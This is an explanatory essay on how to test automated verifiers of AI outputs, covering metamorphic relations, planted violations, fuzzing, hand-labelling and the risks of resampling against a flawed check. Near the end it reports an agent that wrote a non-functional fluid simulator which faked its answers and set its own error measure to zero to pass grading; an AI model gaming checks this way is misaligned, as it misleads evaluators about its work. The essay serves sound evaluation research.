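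Some instructions constrain the code itself, such as a requirement to use a certain language or remove an outdated component. Verifiers in *Multi-step SWE* inspect the source code only to enforce such constraints. Similarly, a log check should enforce a procedure only if the agent's instructions require it. Otherwise, the agent should be free to reach the final state in its own way.

Many steps also include public checks that an agent can run while it works to help confirm that it has understood the instruction. The final verdict usually depends on different, hidden cases, because passing the public ones proves little. In a task on web-page layout, one agent's program passed every public test but gave some page elements the wrong size. The public suite had only 2 tests for that kind of layout, compared with 22 in the hidden suite.

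## Testing a verifier with metamorphic relations

Testers can rarely check a verifier against a published standard, because nobody has a list of the right verdicts for every response a model might write. People can label a sample by hand, but that takes time and they may disagree. Metamorphic testing can find some of a verifier's mistakes without labels. The tester takes two responses whose right verdicts must be related in a known way, and checks whether the verifier's verdicts are related in that way.

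### The original idea

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed building new tests from the ones a program passes, although testers usually pay most attention to the ones it fails. In one example, a faulty program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports 25 in sixth place. Its neighbours, 18 and 40, must then be in fifth and seventh place, but the program reports both as missing because it skips one entry too many when it moves to the right half of the list.

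The method is most useful when the right answer is hard to find. In a large road network, confirming that a route is the shortest could mean comparing it with every other route. But if all the roads run both ways, the shortest route from A to B is as long as the shortest route from B to A. A program that gives different lengths for the two directions must be wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the true length.

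*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses the sine function as its standard example. Few people know the sine of 12, but sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so the sines of 12 and π − 12 (about −8.858) must be equal. This rule is a metamorphic relation. A program that mistakenly treats its inputs as degrees returns 0.208 for the first and −0.154 for the second. The mismatch reveals a fault without anyone looking up the true value, −0.5366.

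A program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. One that returns twice the sine passes this test because it doubles both sides. *PSALM* by Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) includes a relation that would catch it:

sin(x + y) = sin(x) sin(90° − y) + sin(y) sin(90° − x)

Doubling every sine doubles the left side but quadruples the right. A program that always returns 0 still passes both tests. Satisfying the relations is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient, as *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing learned policies, points out.

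Simple relations can find faults that other tests miss. In their review *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) describe how researchers used a single relation to find more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* that the method is now part of an international software testing standard. They recommend testing each input with several different relations, and found that test suites built this way usually detected more faults.

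### Relations for a verifier

A verifier outputs a pass or a fail. To test it, the tester edits a response and works out how the edit could affect compliance with the constraint. If the edit can't affect compliance, the verdict must stay the same. If it can only improve compliance, a pass must stay a pass. If it breaks the constraint, a pass must become a fail.

| Constraint | Edit to the response | Required verdict |
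|---|---|---|
| Any rule about the words a person reads | Add a newline at the end | Same as before |
| Mention "refund" at least twice | Change straight quotation marks to curly ones | Same as before |
| No commas | Add one comma | Fail |
| No commas | Delete every comma | Pass |
| At least 400 words | Add a word | A pass stays a pass |
| At most 100 words | Delete a word | A pass stays a pass |
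| Exactly 100 words | Add a word | A pass becomes a fail |
| End with an exact sentence | Add a different sentence after it | Fail |

If adding only a newline changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which. The comma tests are more informative because the tester knows the right verdict for the edited response, so a pass after a comma is added must be a false pass.

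A verifier that makes the same mistake every time can still satisfy a metamorphic relation. Suppose a word counter always counts one word too many. Under "exactly 100 words", it passes a 99-word answer and fails the same answer with a word added. Both verdicts are wrong, but the relation holds because adding a word turned a pass into a fail. Counting the words of one answer by hand would reveal the error.

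A longer test of "at least 400 words" adds words one at a time to a 380-word answer and checks the verdict after each addition. The verdict may change from fail to pass once but must never change back. A judging model that estimates length instead of counting may break this rule. The test will not catch a program that mistakenly sets the minimum at 390, because the relation constrains only the order of the verdicts, not the word count at which they change.

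IFEval's loose check fails the newline test because a trailing newline stops it from removing the last line of text. It also fails the comma test whenever the tester adds the comma to the first or last line of an otherwise compliant answer.

Another relation keeps the response fixed and changes the verifier. Any response that passes a strict check must also pass a lenient one for the same constraint. IFEval's two checks always satisfy this relation, but two differently worded instructions to a judging model may not, so an evaluator who calls one of them stricter should test whether the relation holds. The two instructions in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues satisfy it on the sample, since all 902 changed verdicts went in the same direction. Loosening the constraint gives a similar relation, because an answer that passes "at most 100 words" must also pass "at most 110 words".

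### Why a verifier must also react to changes

A verifier that passes everything satisfies every relation that requires the verdict to stay the same, just as the program that always returns 0 satisfies the sine relations. It would get a perfect score if it were tested only with harmless edits.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two quantities. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and R is the share of edits altering the correct verdict that also alter the judge's. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes it after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The average of S and R is 0.5 for both judges, although neither judge's response depends on what the edit did. The researchers prove that any value of S can occur with any value of R, so a high S is not evidence of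 a high R.

The researchers tested seven models as judges of whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators, rather than models, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts, which let them compare judges at similar values of S. With S at 0.945, R was only 0.319. The judges kept their verdicts after nearly all harmless edits, but also after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them.

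The judges noticed some kinds of overclaiming more often than others. Changing a claim about one river basin into a claim about all basins widens its scope. Changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes a claim stronger without changing its scope. R was 12.1 percentage points higher for changes of scope than for changes of strength, and all seven judges showed a difference in that direction. An evaluator who tested only one kind of edit would misestimate the judge's sensitivity.

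### Choosing relations that are true

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the constraint. Changing straight quotation marks to curly ones makes no difference to a reader but makes a JSON file invalid. In *SANE* (2026), Ludwick and Hsiao give similar examples for judging models. Formatting doesn't affect whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it may affect whether the summary looks professional. Adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and may raise one for coverage.

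Their system has a language model read a judge's instructions and propose relations to suit them. It then checks each test with three questions:

1. Does the proposed relation fit what the judge is supposed to measure?
2. Does the edited text contain the intended change?
3. Does the expected effect on the score hold for this particular text?

The third question matters because a relation can be sound in general but fail on a particular example. Adding a word to a response usually doesn't change whether it mentions "refund" exactly once, but it can if the added word is "refund".

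Across five qualities, including toxicity and professionalism, the system produced 108 different relations that fitted the judges' purposes, compared with seven from an older tool with a fixed list. Its ranking of 11 judging models on faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.852 with the ranking from a human-labelled benchmark (1 would be the same order), compared with 0.100 for the older tool. However, language models also answered the three validity questions, so the system could accept a bad relation if those models made the same mistake.

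Even the trailing-newline relation has exceptions. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatically written test for a program that reads YAML, a data format. The test assumed that extra whitespace at the end of a file changes nothing, but some YAML text blocks can include that whitespace in their content, so the test raised false alarms. The researchers had ChatGPT revise the test. This removed the false alarms that followed the pattern they had shown it, but others remained. When a verifier breaks a relation, the tester should check the relation as well as the verifier.

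### An audit of four mathematics verifiers

In September 2026, Xin used this method in *Where the Verifier Fails* to test programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference answer. The acceptance rates that Gupta and Joshi quote in their survey come from this audit.

Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers with 43 transformations, then gave the verifier the original as the reference and the rewrite as the model's answer. Some transformations kept the mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop after a fraction, so any rejection of these rewrites was a false fail. Others changed the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, so any acceptance was a false pass. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts without anyone having to label an answer.

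It covered four verifiers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the company Hugging Face. One looks for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which one half is written "\frac{1}{2}", and the other looks for plain expressions. The third verifier, taken from DeepSeek's mathematics models, tidies the text of both answers and compares the results. The fourth tries an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then a comparison by algebra software.

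Xin drew up a table, called a contract matrix, of the kinds of answer each verifier is meant to handle, and counted errors only on those. A program that isn't meant to handle sets, for example, shouldn't be penalized for rejecting them. The matrix also separates faults from differences in specification. The LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of answers written inside a LaTeX box command, the plain configuration accepted 8.0%, and the text comparison accepted none. Xin reports these results separately because a verifier may reasonably require an answer without a box.

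The first three columns of figures below come from the audit. The last, calculated from the audit's counts, compares all four verifiers on the same 31,266 equivalent rewrites, ignoring the contract matrix.

| Verifier | Rewrites within its contract | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
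| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the verifiers' contracts covered different sets of rewrites. The text comparison leads by 7.9 points when each verifier is judged on its own contract, but trails the cascade slightly when all four are tested on the same rewrites. The difference comes from 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions outside the text comparison's contract, all of which it rejected. Xin acknowledges that the contract is a judgement, and the published code includes it so that others can dispute it. Those rejections still matter to an evaluator whose model often writes unreduced fractions, even though the contract doesn't cover them.

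The two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, or about 15,600. The LaTeX configuration accepted about 13,800 that the plain one rejected, and the plain one accepted roughly 1,800 that the LaTeX one rejected. Researchers who report only that they scored with Math-Verify leave out a setting that could change the result substantially.

**Whitespace and punctuation** accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures within its contract and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. Both accepted "\frac{1}{2}" but rejected it when a full stop or newline followed. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation system accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of reading LaTeX. Xin's result suggests that simpler fixes, such as removing stray characters before comparing answers, may solve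 much of the problem.

The 93.0% also reflects the mix of tests, since whitespace and punctuation edits made up half of the equivalent rewrites. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of these edits and a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%. Sets contributed only 3.8% of its failures because there were far fewer of them. How many points a model loses to each fault in practice depends on how often it ends its answers with a full stop and how often it writes sets.

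The cascade's numerical step accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, because it has a relative tolerance of one in ten thousand. For a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted error is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 passes. For 9,000, the permitted error is 0.9, so 9,001 fails.

In the audit, the cascade showed this step, rejecting all 1,081 off-by-one answers for references below 10,000 and accepting all 206 for references of 10,000 or more. The overall false-pass rate was 16.0%, but it depends on the mix of reference sizes in the test. A benchmark with only small answers would miss the fault, while one with only large answers would give a rate of 100%. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer. For questions whose answer is a count, requiring whole numbers to match exactly would fix the cascade without removing the tolerance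 that decimals need.

Xin counts crashes, timeouts and unreadable answers separately from rejections, and reports each verifier's coverage, the share of inputs that got a verdict. The cascade's coverage was 87.3%, and every verdict it returned on an equivalent rewrite was correct. All 3,967 of its failures were answers it could not read, including every set and every unreduced fraction, so it needs to read more answer formats. The text comparison always returned a verdict, but its mistakes were rejections of correct answers, so it needs a better way to compare answers.

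Ignoring coverage can also make a verifier look better than it is. A verifier that crashes on every wrong answer accepts none of them, so its false-pass rate appears to be zero. Xin reports the rate as unavailable in such cases. Evaluators can do the same, and should publish coverage next to the error rates.

The audit doesn't show how much any model's benchmark score would change, because models don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. It covers only open-source verifiers. Xin generated 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers artificially, mainly because sets and intervals are rare in the original datasets. Without the artificial answers, acceptance was 57.5% for the plain configuration, 84.1% for the LaTeX one, 87.8% for the text comparison and 88.3% for the cascade. Xin concludes that the artificial answers did not drive the results, and the large differences remain. But the gap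 between the highest and lowest acceptance rates shrinks from 41 points to 31, and the cascade moves ahead of the text comparison.

### Relations that hold only approximately

The mathematics verifiers give the same verdict each time they see the same answer, but a judging model may not. If a judging model passes a response and then fails it after the tester adds a newline, the newline may not have caused the change.

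Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random behaviour. As Segura and colleagues describe it, the tester runs the program many times on both the original and edited inputs, then compares the two sets of results with a statistical test. Suppose a judging model passes a response in 18 of 20 runs before an edit and 16 of 20 after it. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise about 66% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. If the model passed the edited response in only 10 of 20 runs, the probability would be about 1.4%, which is reasonable evidence that the edit affects how often the model passes the response.

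The tester has to choose a significance threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a hundred harmless edits could produce up to about five false alarms. A stricter threshold produces fewer but misses more real effects unless the tester adds runs. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the verifier ignores the edit, especially after only 20 runs. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the same approach to neural networks, which can turn out differently each time they are trained because training starts from random values.

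For judges that give numerical scores, a relation can include an allowance for noise. In one of their tests, Ludwick and Hsiao add belittling remarks to a neutral passage and require that

new toxicity score ≥ old toxicity score − ε

where ε is the drop they are willing to attribute to chance. A large ε hides real faults and a small one raises false alarms, so the test of the verifier has a tolerance of its own. Setting it can take considerable work. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), which applies five relations to robots controlled by AI models, leaves automatic calibration of such thresholds to future research.

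*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses a different approximation to test action policies, programs that choose what an agent does in each situation. If a simulated car crashes, the policy may have made a mistake, or the crash may have been unavoidable. Finding out directly would require knowing the best possible way to drive.

The researchers instead compared pairs of situations in which one was clearly easier. Removing a car from the road ahead makes a crash easier to avoid, because any driving that worked before will still work. If the policy gets through the harder situation but crashes in the easier one, that crash was avoidable. But if the policy crashes in both, the comparison doesn't show whether either crash was avoidable.

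Traffic in the simulation is partly random, so the proper test compares crash probabilities, which the researchers estimated from 50 runs each. They also used a faster test that fixes the random events and compares a single run of each situation. This can be unfair to the policy, because a decision that leads to a crash in one sequence of events may be the safest choice on average.

Both approximations worked well in the driving game, where the researchers could calculate the exact answer. On average, the slower test found 553.2 of the 588.7 situations in which the policy was at fault, and the faster one found 71.2 of the 79.8 faulty runs. In a game about landing a spacecraft, 98% of the faults that the faster test reported also showed up in the comparison of estimated probabilities. At least half of the failed landings that the researchers examined were unavoidable, so a check that counted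 every crash as the policy's mistake would have been much too strict.

If the tester makes the situation too easy, for example by removing most of the traffic, even a bad policy will rarely crash, so the researchers made one small change at a time. They designed these changes by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* shows how to derive such changes automatically for some planning problems.

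The same reasoning applies to constraints on agents that use tools. If an agent completes a task with at most five tool calls, the same task can also be completed under a limit of ten. If an agent exceeds the limit of ten, the failure can't be explained by the task being impossible.

### Relations applied to the model

Most metamorphic tests of language models edit the prompt and compare the model's responses, which tests the model and the verifier together. If the tester instead edits an existing response, the model doesn't run again, so any change in the verdict must come from the verifier.

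The October 2026 study by Zhan and colleagues is an example of a test on the model. They gave models 100 short tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three responses to each version of the instruction. Across eleven models, 49.5% of responses complied with "Answer using exactly N words". With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", compliance fell to 28.9%, a drop of 20.5 percentage points before rounding (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 29.0). Both versions used the same required lengths and word counter.

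The drop probably occurred because the models behaved differently, not because of the counter. The average response missed the target by 0.71 words under the first wording and 2.96 under the second. A disagreement over a hyphen or a heading mark would rarely produce a difference that large in such short answers.

Negative wording doesn't explain the result either. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" reduced compliance by only 2.6 points, and "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" raised it by 0.7. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The effect also varies with the constraint:

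| Constraint | Positive wording | Direct prohibition | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only JSON with the required fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Each row covers six models. The "avoid" wording gave the lowest compliance for the first two constraints and the highest for JSON, so an evaluator can't correct for wording by adding a fixed number of points.

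A test like this is fair only if the two instructions mean the same thing. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether each of the six main wordings required exactly N words, and at least 90% of the judgements for every wording were yes. All five also agreed that another version, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", required exactly N words, yet compliance with it was 12.2 points lower than with the positive wording. Five people are a small sample, but their agreement makes it unlikely that ambiguity explains the whole gap.

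Tests on models are harder to interpret when the responses are longer and have no exact count to compare. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models. Some edits accidentally changed the meaning of the prompt, and two different responses could both be acceptable. The researchers used a program to score how similar the responses were, and its errors could also make a test fail. An evaluator who tests the verifier on fixed responses can rule out some of these explanations before attributing a failure to the model.

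A fault in a verifier is also usually easier to fix than a fault in a model. An evaluator can trace why a verifier accepts 10,001 for 10,000 to one tolerance setting in the cascade, but a model's sensitivity to the word "avoid" may come from any of its billions of parameters or from training data the evaluator has never seen.

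## Testing a verifier with planted violations and hand-labelled responses

An evaluator can test a verifier by planting many violations of different kinds, such as adding a comma to a response that must not contain any, and counting how many the verifier catches.

Software testers call this mutation testing. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and run the tests again. The share of altered programs that the tests reject is the mutation score. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and testers try to leave these out of the count. An evaluator applies the method to a verifier by altering compliant responses instead of programs.

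### OASIs

*OASIs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that looks for both kinds of error in Java assertions. It first searches for false fails by generating inputs on which the assertion fails although the program is right. In one example, a function subtracts y from x, and the assertion requires that the result not equal x. With x = 1057 and y = 0, the subtraction is correct but the assertion fails.

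To find false passes, the tool plants faults in the program and looks for an input on which a fault changes a value but the assertion still holds. Suppose a function returns the larger of a and b, and the assertion requires the result to be at least as large as both. The tool changes the function to return −a instead of a when a is larger. For a = −1 and b = −110, the altered function returns 1, which is wrong but still larger than both inputs, so the assertion holds. A programmer can fix the assertion by also requiring the result to equal a or b.

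A person has to make each repair, because the code shows what the program does, not what its author intended. The tool then checks the repaired assertion, and the cycle usually ends after one to three rounds. On average, the repairs raised the share of planted faults caught from about 50% to 98%, a gain of 48.6 percentage points. This average includes programs that began with no assertions, which gained 85.9 points. Assertions that programmers had written by hand gained 19.9. The final scores are high partly because the cycle ends only when the tool can find no more faults that the assertions miss. The tool's first author also made all the repairs. But the work exposed four real bugs in Apache Commons Math, a Java library, which its developers then fixed.

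In their later human studies, Jahangirova and colleagues asked other people to judge whether an assertion could give a false pass, a false fail or neither. The 29% accuracy mentioned earlier comes from 234 such judgements. The 33 master's students were right 25% of the time, and the six professional developers 47%. "I don't know" made up 22% of the answers and counted as wrong. Without those answers, accuracy was 37%, barely better than guessing among three options. The most common mistake was to judge an assertion sound when it could miss a fault.

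Another 29 people tried to repair two assertions about a stack, a list in which items are added and removed at one end, knowing which kind of error each assertion made. The first gave false fails. Six of the 14 people working by hand repaired it fully, as did all 15 who had the tool. The second gave false passes because it checked that removing the top item emptied that item's place, but not that the rest of the stack stayed the same. Nobody working by hand repaired it fully, and only five people with the tool did.

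### Changes that nobody requested

Verifiers for agents can have the same gap. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) hand-edited correct runs from two benchmarks, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which sets browser tasks in business software. Some edits left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, while others added a change that wasn't part of the task.

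| Planted change | False passes in AppWorld | False passes in WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 runs | 0 of 93 runs |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 runs | 36 of 36 runs |

In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich's edited run sent one of the requests twice. The tests passed the run because they matched requests to coworkers but didn't count the requests. After Abrich added a count to the tests for the two affected types of task, they rejected all six duplicates and still passed all six correct runs. In WorkArena, the edited runs filled in an extra field on a form. A script on the page is supposed to detect this, but its record disappears when the agent submits the form and a new page loads, so a verifier that runs only after submission misses the change.

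Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. The results show that the gaps exist, but not how often agents make these mistakes.

A planted change may also be harmless. Nine WorkArena runs that skipped a required field correctly passed because the field's default value was already right. In 33 AppWorld runs, repeating the last action produced no additional recorded change to the data, so Abrich did not count those passes as errors. An evaluator therefore needs a second way to confirm that each planted violation breaks the constraint. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers agents that work across several applications, 5,929 planted changes triggered none of the checks. That count alone doesn't show how many were missed errors and how many never affected the result.

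### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones it handles badly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a study from June 2026, applies fuzzing to verifiers. A lenient verifier and a stricter one check the same generated responses, and the evaluator inspects each response that only the lenient one accepts. Each time, either the lenient verifier gave a false pass or the strict one gave a false fail.

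One experiment used 500 incorrect tool calls, which are requests that a model writes in JSON to make a program do something. The most lenient verifier checked only that the required fields were present. The study then added one check at a time:

| Latest check added | Incorrect calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 (87.4%) |
| Tool name is correct | 374 (74.8%) |
| Argument values are correct | 187 (37.4%) |
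| No extra fields | 124 (24.8%) |
| No field appears twice | 62 (12.4%) |
| Output contains nothing but the JSON | 0 |

The lenient verifier's bugs were deliberate, and the generated calls contained the faults that the added checks test for. The fall to zero shows that the checks work, but not how common such bugs are in practice. None of the 500 calls was correct, so a verifier that rejected every call would also have reached zero.

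How useful a check appears can depend on which checks come before it. In a similar experiment with 120 wrong mathematical answers, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false passes from 100 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then removed none, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. The contradiction check might have removed some if it had come first.

The study also tested existing software on 100 mathematical answers, 40 of them correct. Math-Verify accepted all 40 and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones. Those ten contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer in the required form, so they were wrong only under the study's stricter specification. A checker based on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted only the 40 correct answers, but it could read just 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. This didn't cause it to reject any correct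 answers in this test, but it could reject many from a model that often uses a format it can't read.

### What planted cases miss

The person or model that writes the test cases may share the mistaken assumptions built into the verifier. In *VerifierBench*, models wrote verifiers and could test them on their own examples. For a Django task, one verifier rejected any patch that edited a package's initialisation file, although the task allowed such edits. The model's example of a good patch edited a different file, so the verifier accepted it and the test didn't reveal the fault.

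More planted violations would not have exposed the unjustified rule, because the verifier might reject a bad patch for breaking that rule rather than for its actual fault, and the verdict would still be correct. An evaluator can find such rules by tracing each condition in the verifier back to the instruction, then testing compliant responses that vary whatever the instruction leaves open. The researchers closely examined 16 verifiers with unjustified rules. For eight of them, the only good solutions the models had tried were ones the extra rule happened to allow. For the other eight, no complete good solution had passed in the models' tests.

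*VerifierBench* also checks the test cases with mutation testing, which alters one condition at a time in each reference verifier and requires at least one test case to get a different verdict. If none does, the test cases do not test that condition. This was one of six screening checks that together removed 45 of 267 tasks because of faults in the original benchmarks. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

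A verifier can also do well on planted cases because its designers adjusted it to fit them. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that compares the outputs of scientific programs. Their early set of planted errors was too easy, so they added harder cases, including numbers just inside and just outside the permitted tolerance. The final version made no mistakes on 35,873 cases, but the researchers had used those cases to set its tolerances.

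They then froze the verifier and tested it on 1,200 new cases, where it made nine errors. In six of them, it rejected a valid 3D shape because the shape's surface had been divided into different triangles. The test included only 24 valid shapes, so the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of them, although its overall error rate was 0.75%.

In a blinded review, two annotators judged 200 of the new cases, half planted as valid and half as invalid. They agreed on 96% of the cases before settling their differences. By their final judgement, the verifier passed two invalid cases and failed two valid ones, and four of the planted labels were also wrong. The verifier's 2% error rates apply to this balanced set of planted cases and may be higher or lower on outputs that agents produce themselves.

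### Labelling real responses

Models make mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and only real responses show how common each mistake is. An evaluator therefore needs people to read a sample of these responses and decide which ones comply.

A simple random sample is a poor use of their time. Suppose a strict and a lenient check both score 1,000 responses. Both pass 850, both fail 100, and only the lenient one passes the other 50. A random sample of 250 would include about 12 of the 50 disagreements and 25 of the responses that failed both checks. A better plan for the same number of labels is:

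1. **Sample passes and fails separately.** Label 100 of the 850 responses that passed both checks and all 100 that failed both. These labels can reveal errors that the two checks share.
2. **Oversample the disagreements.** Label all 50. The checks give the same verdict on everything else, so these labels are enough to settle which check is more accurate on this batch.
3. **Record how many responses each label represents.** Each label from the group of 850 stands for 8.5 responses, while each label from the other groups stands for one. An evaluator needs these weights to estimate error rates and correct the compliance rate.
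4. **Hide the verdicts.** Mix the groups together and remove the verdicts and the models' names. A labeller who knows that a response failed may look for a reason to agree.
5. **Use at least two labellers.** Give them the written constraint and its conventions, and record how often they disagree before they discuss any cases.

If neither check is stricter than the other, there are two groups of disagreements, and the evaluator should sample both.

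### How much a clean sample proves

If a labeller reads 100 randomly chosen passes and finds no violations, the error rate among all passes could still be about 3%. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. If the error rate were 1%, the sample would contain no errors about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For a sample of n responses with no errors, the 95% upper limit p on the error rate satisfies

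(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If hand labelling finds no errors in a large sample of n verdicts, the 95% upper limit on the verifier's error rate is roughly 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 300 verdicts with no errors to show that the rate is below 1%. The limit applies only to the group that the sample came from, so finding no errors in a hundred passes gives no information about how often the verifier wrongly fails a response.

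In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) checked their verifiers with much smaller samples. Their benchmark combines up to 20 instructions in one prompt, such as "output JSON" and a word limit, and checks each instruction with a fixed rule. They labelled responses by hand without seeing the verifiers' verdicts, producing about 500 labels. Of the 19 verifiers they audited this way, 18 matched the labels exactly. The other, which checks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses.

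Each of the 18 verifiers had only 15 to 31 labels. Even if the labelled responses were random samples, a verifier that agreed with all 15 of its labels could still be wrong on up to 18% of responses, and one that agreed with all 31 could be wrong on up to 9%. Anand and Chattaraj acknowledge that they have yet to do a fuller audit with 100 labels for each instruction.

The hand labelling was still useful. An earlier pilot audit changed 8% of the verdicts and led the researchers to ignore cosmetic differences, such as the capitalisation of headings. The main audit exposed a bug in the check that limits a title to ten words. If a response began with a line of code-formatting marks, the check treated that line as the title and passed it. The exact match reported for this verifier was measured after the bug was fixed. An evaluator who repairs a check should test it again on newly labelled responses,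 because the old ones may show only that the known bug is gone.

### When nobody can label by eye

Some outputs are too complex for a person to label by reading them. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, agents write entire programs, such as circuit simulators and accounting systems. The researchers found their 28 verifier defects mainly by investigating suspicious results. They had at first blamed the model for nearly all of these defects, so they looked for ways to detect them without relying on first impressions.

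One test, the achievability probe, catches error tolerances that no honest solution can meet. The researchers solved each case with the method that the instructions prescribe, measured the remaining error, and compared it with the error the verifier allowed. The first run found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet. Running the reference solution through the verifier may miss this problem, because the reference and the grading formula can share assumptions.

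They also looked for separate programs that failed in the same way. Three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which turned out to include a scaling factor missing from the instructions. Agreement among models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The task's generator had repaired a self-intersecting shape before measuring it, while the grading code had not.

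The researchers found only two false passes, perhaps partly because they were more likely to investigate unexpected failures than apparent successes. One false pass came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. There were 13 circuit designs, so a program could get full marks by passing 12, even though its other circuit was provably wrong.

The other false pass was in a task to build a fluid-flow simulator. One agent wrote a 134-line program that simulated nothing. It calculated its answers from formulas printed in the instructions and set its reported error measure to zero. The program originally failed because one of its outputs had the wrong name. When the researchers corrected the name and changed nothing else, it passed every check. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed models had written genuine simulators. The verifier should have calculated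 the error measure from the program's output instead of accepting the reported value.

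## Training and selecting models against a check

Hand labels show how often a verifier errs on the kind of responses the evaluator sampled. These error rates can change when developers train a model on the verifier's verdicts, because training makes passing responses more common. They can also be misleading when someone samples many responses to a prompt and keeps one that passes, because the verifier has many chances to make a mistake.

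### Keeping a response that passes

Suppose the company that forbids legal advice has a judging model screen its support assistant's drafts. The judge wrongly passes 2% of drafts that contain legal advice. When a draft fails, the system writes another, up to 50 in all. If a question draws legal advice from the assistant every time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent drafts passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

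The judge is no less accurate than before, but on 64% of such questions the customer receives legal advice.

This assumes the judge has the same 2% chance of error on every draft. If the judge instead passed every bad draft on 2% of the questions and none on the rest, 50 tries would do no more harm than one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on the same response are not independent, so asking the judge again is a poor safeguard.

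The same paper covers models that sometimes comply. Let p be the chance that a response complies, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a compliant response, and f the chance that it accepts a violating one. The share of accepted responses that comply is then

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

If a check passes every compliant response and 2% of noncompliant ones, 98% of the responses that pass are compliant when the model complies half the time, but only 34% are when it complies once in a hundred tries. More tries make it more likely that some response passes, but they can't raise this share. False passes do little harm when there are only a few tries. With N tries, they lower the rate of compliant final responses by at most N times the average false-pass rate, or 10 percentage points for five tries at 2%.

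Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval, the set of programming exercises. They had each model write at least 200 programs per exercise, then checked those that passed the original tests with a much larger suite. The more tries it took to find a passing program, the more likely that program was to be wrong. Models solved the easy exercises in the first few tries, so later tries went mostly to hard ones, where false passes were more common. Weaker models also produced more false passes, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

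False fails matter less here, because the system can keep sampling until a compliant response passes. Stroebl and colleagues also note that they would have missed the gap if they had used the original tests both to select and to score programs.

### Random errors in training

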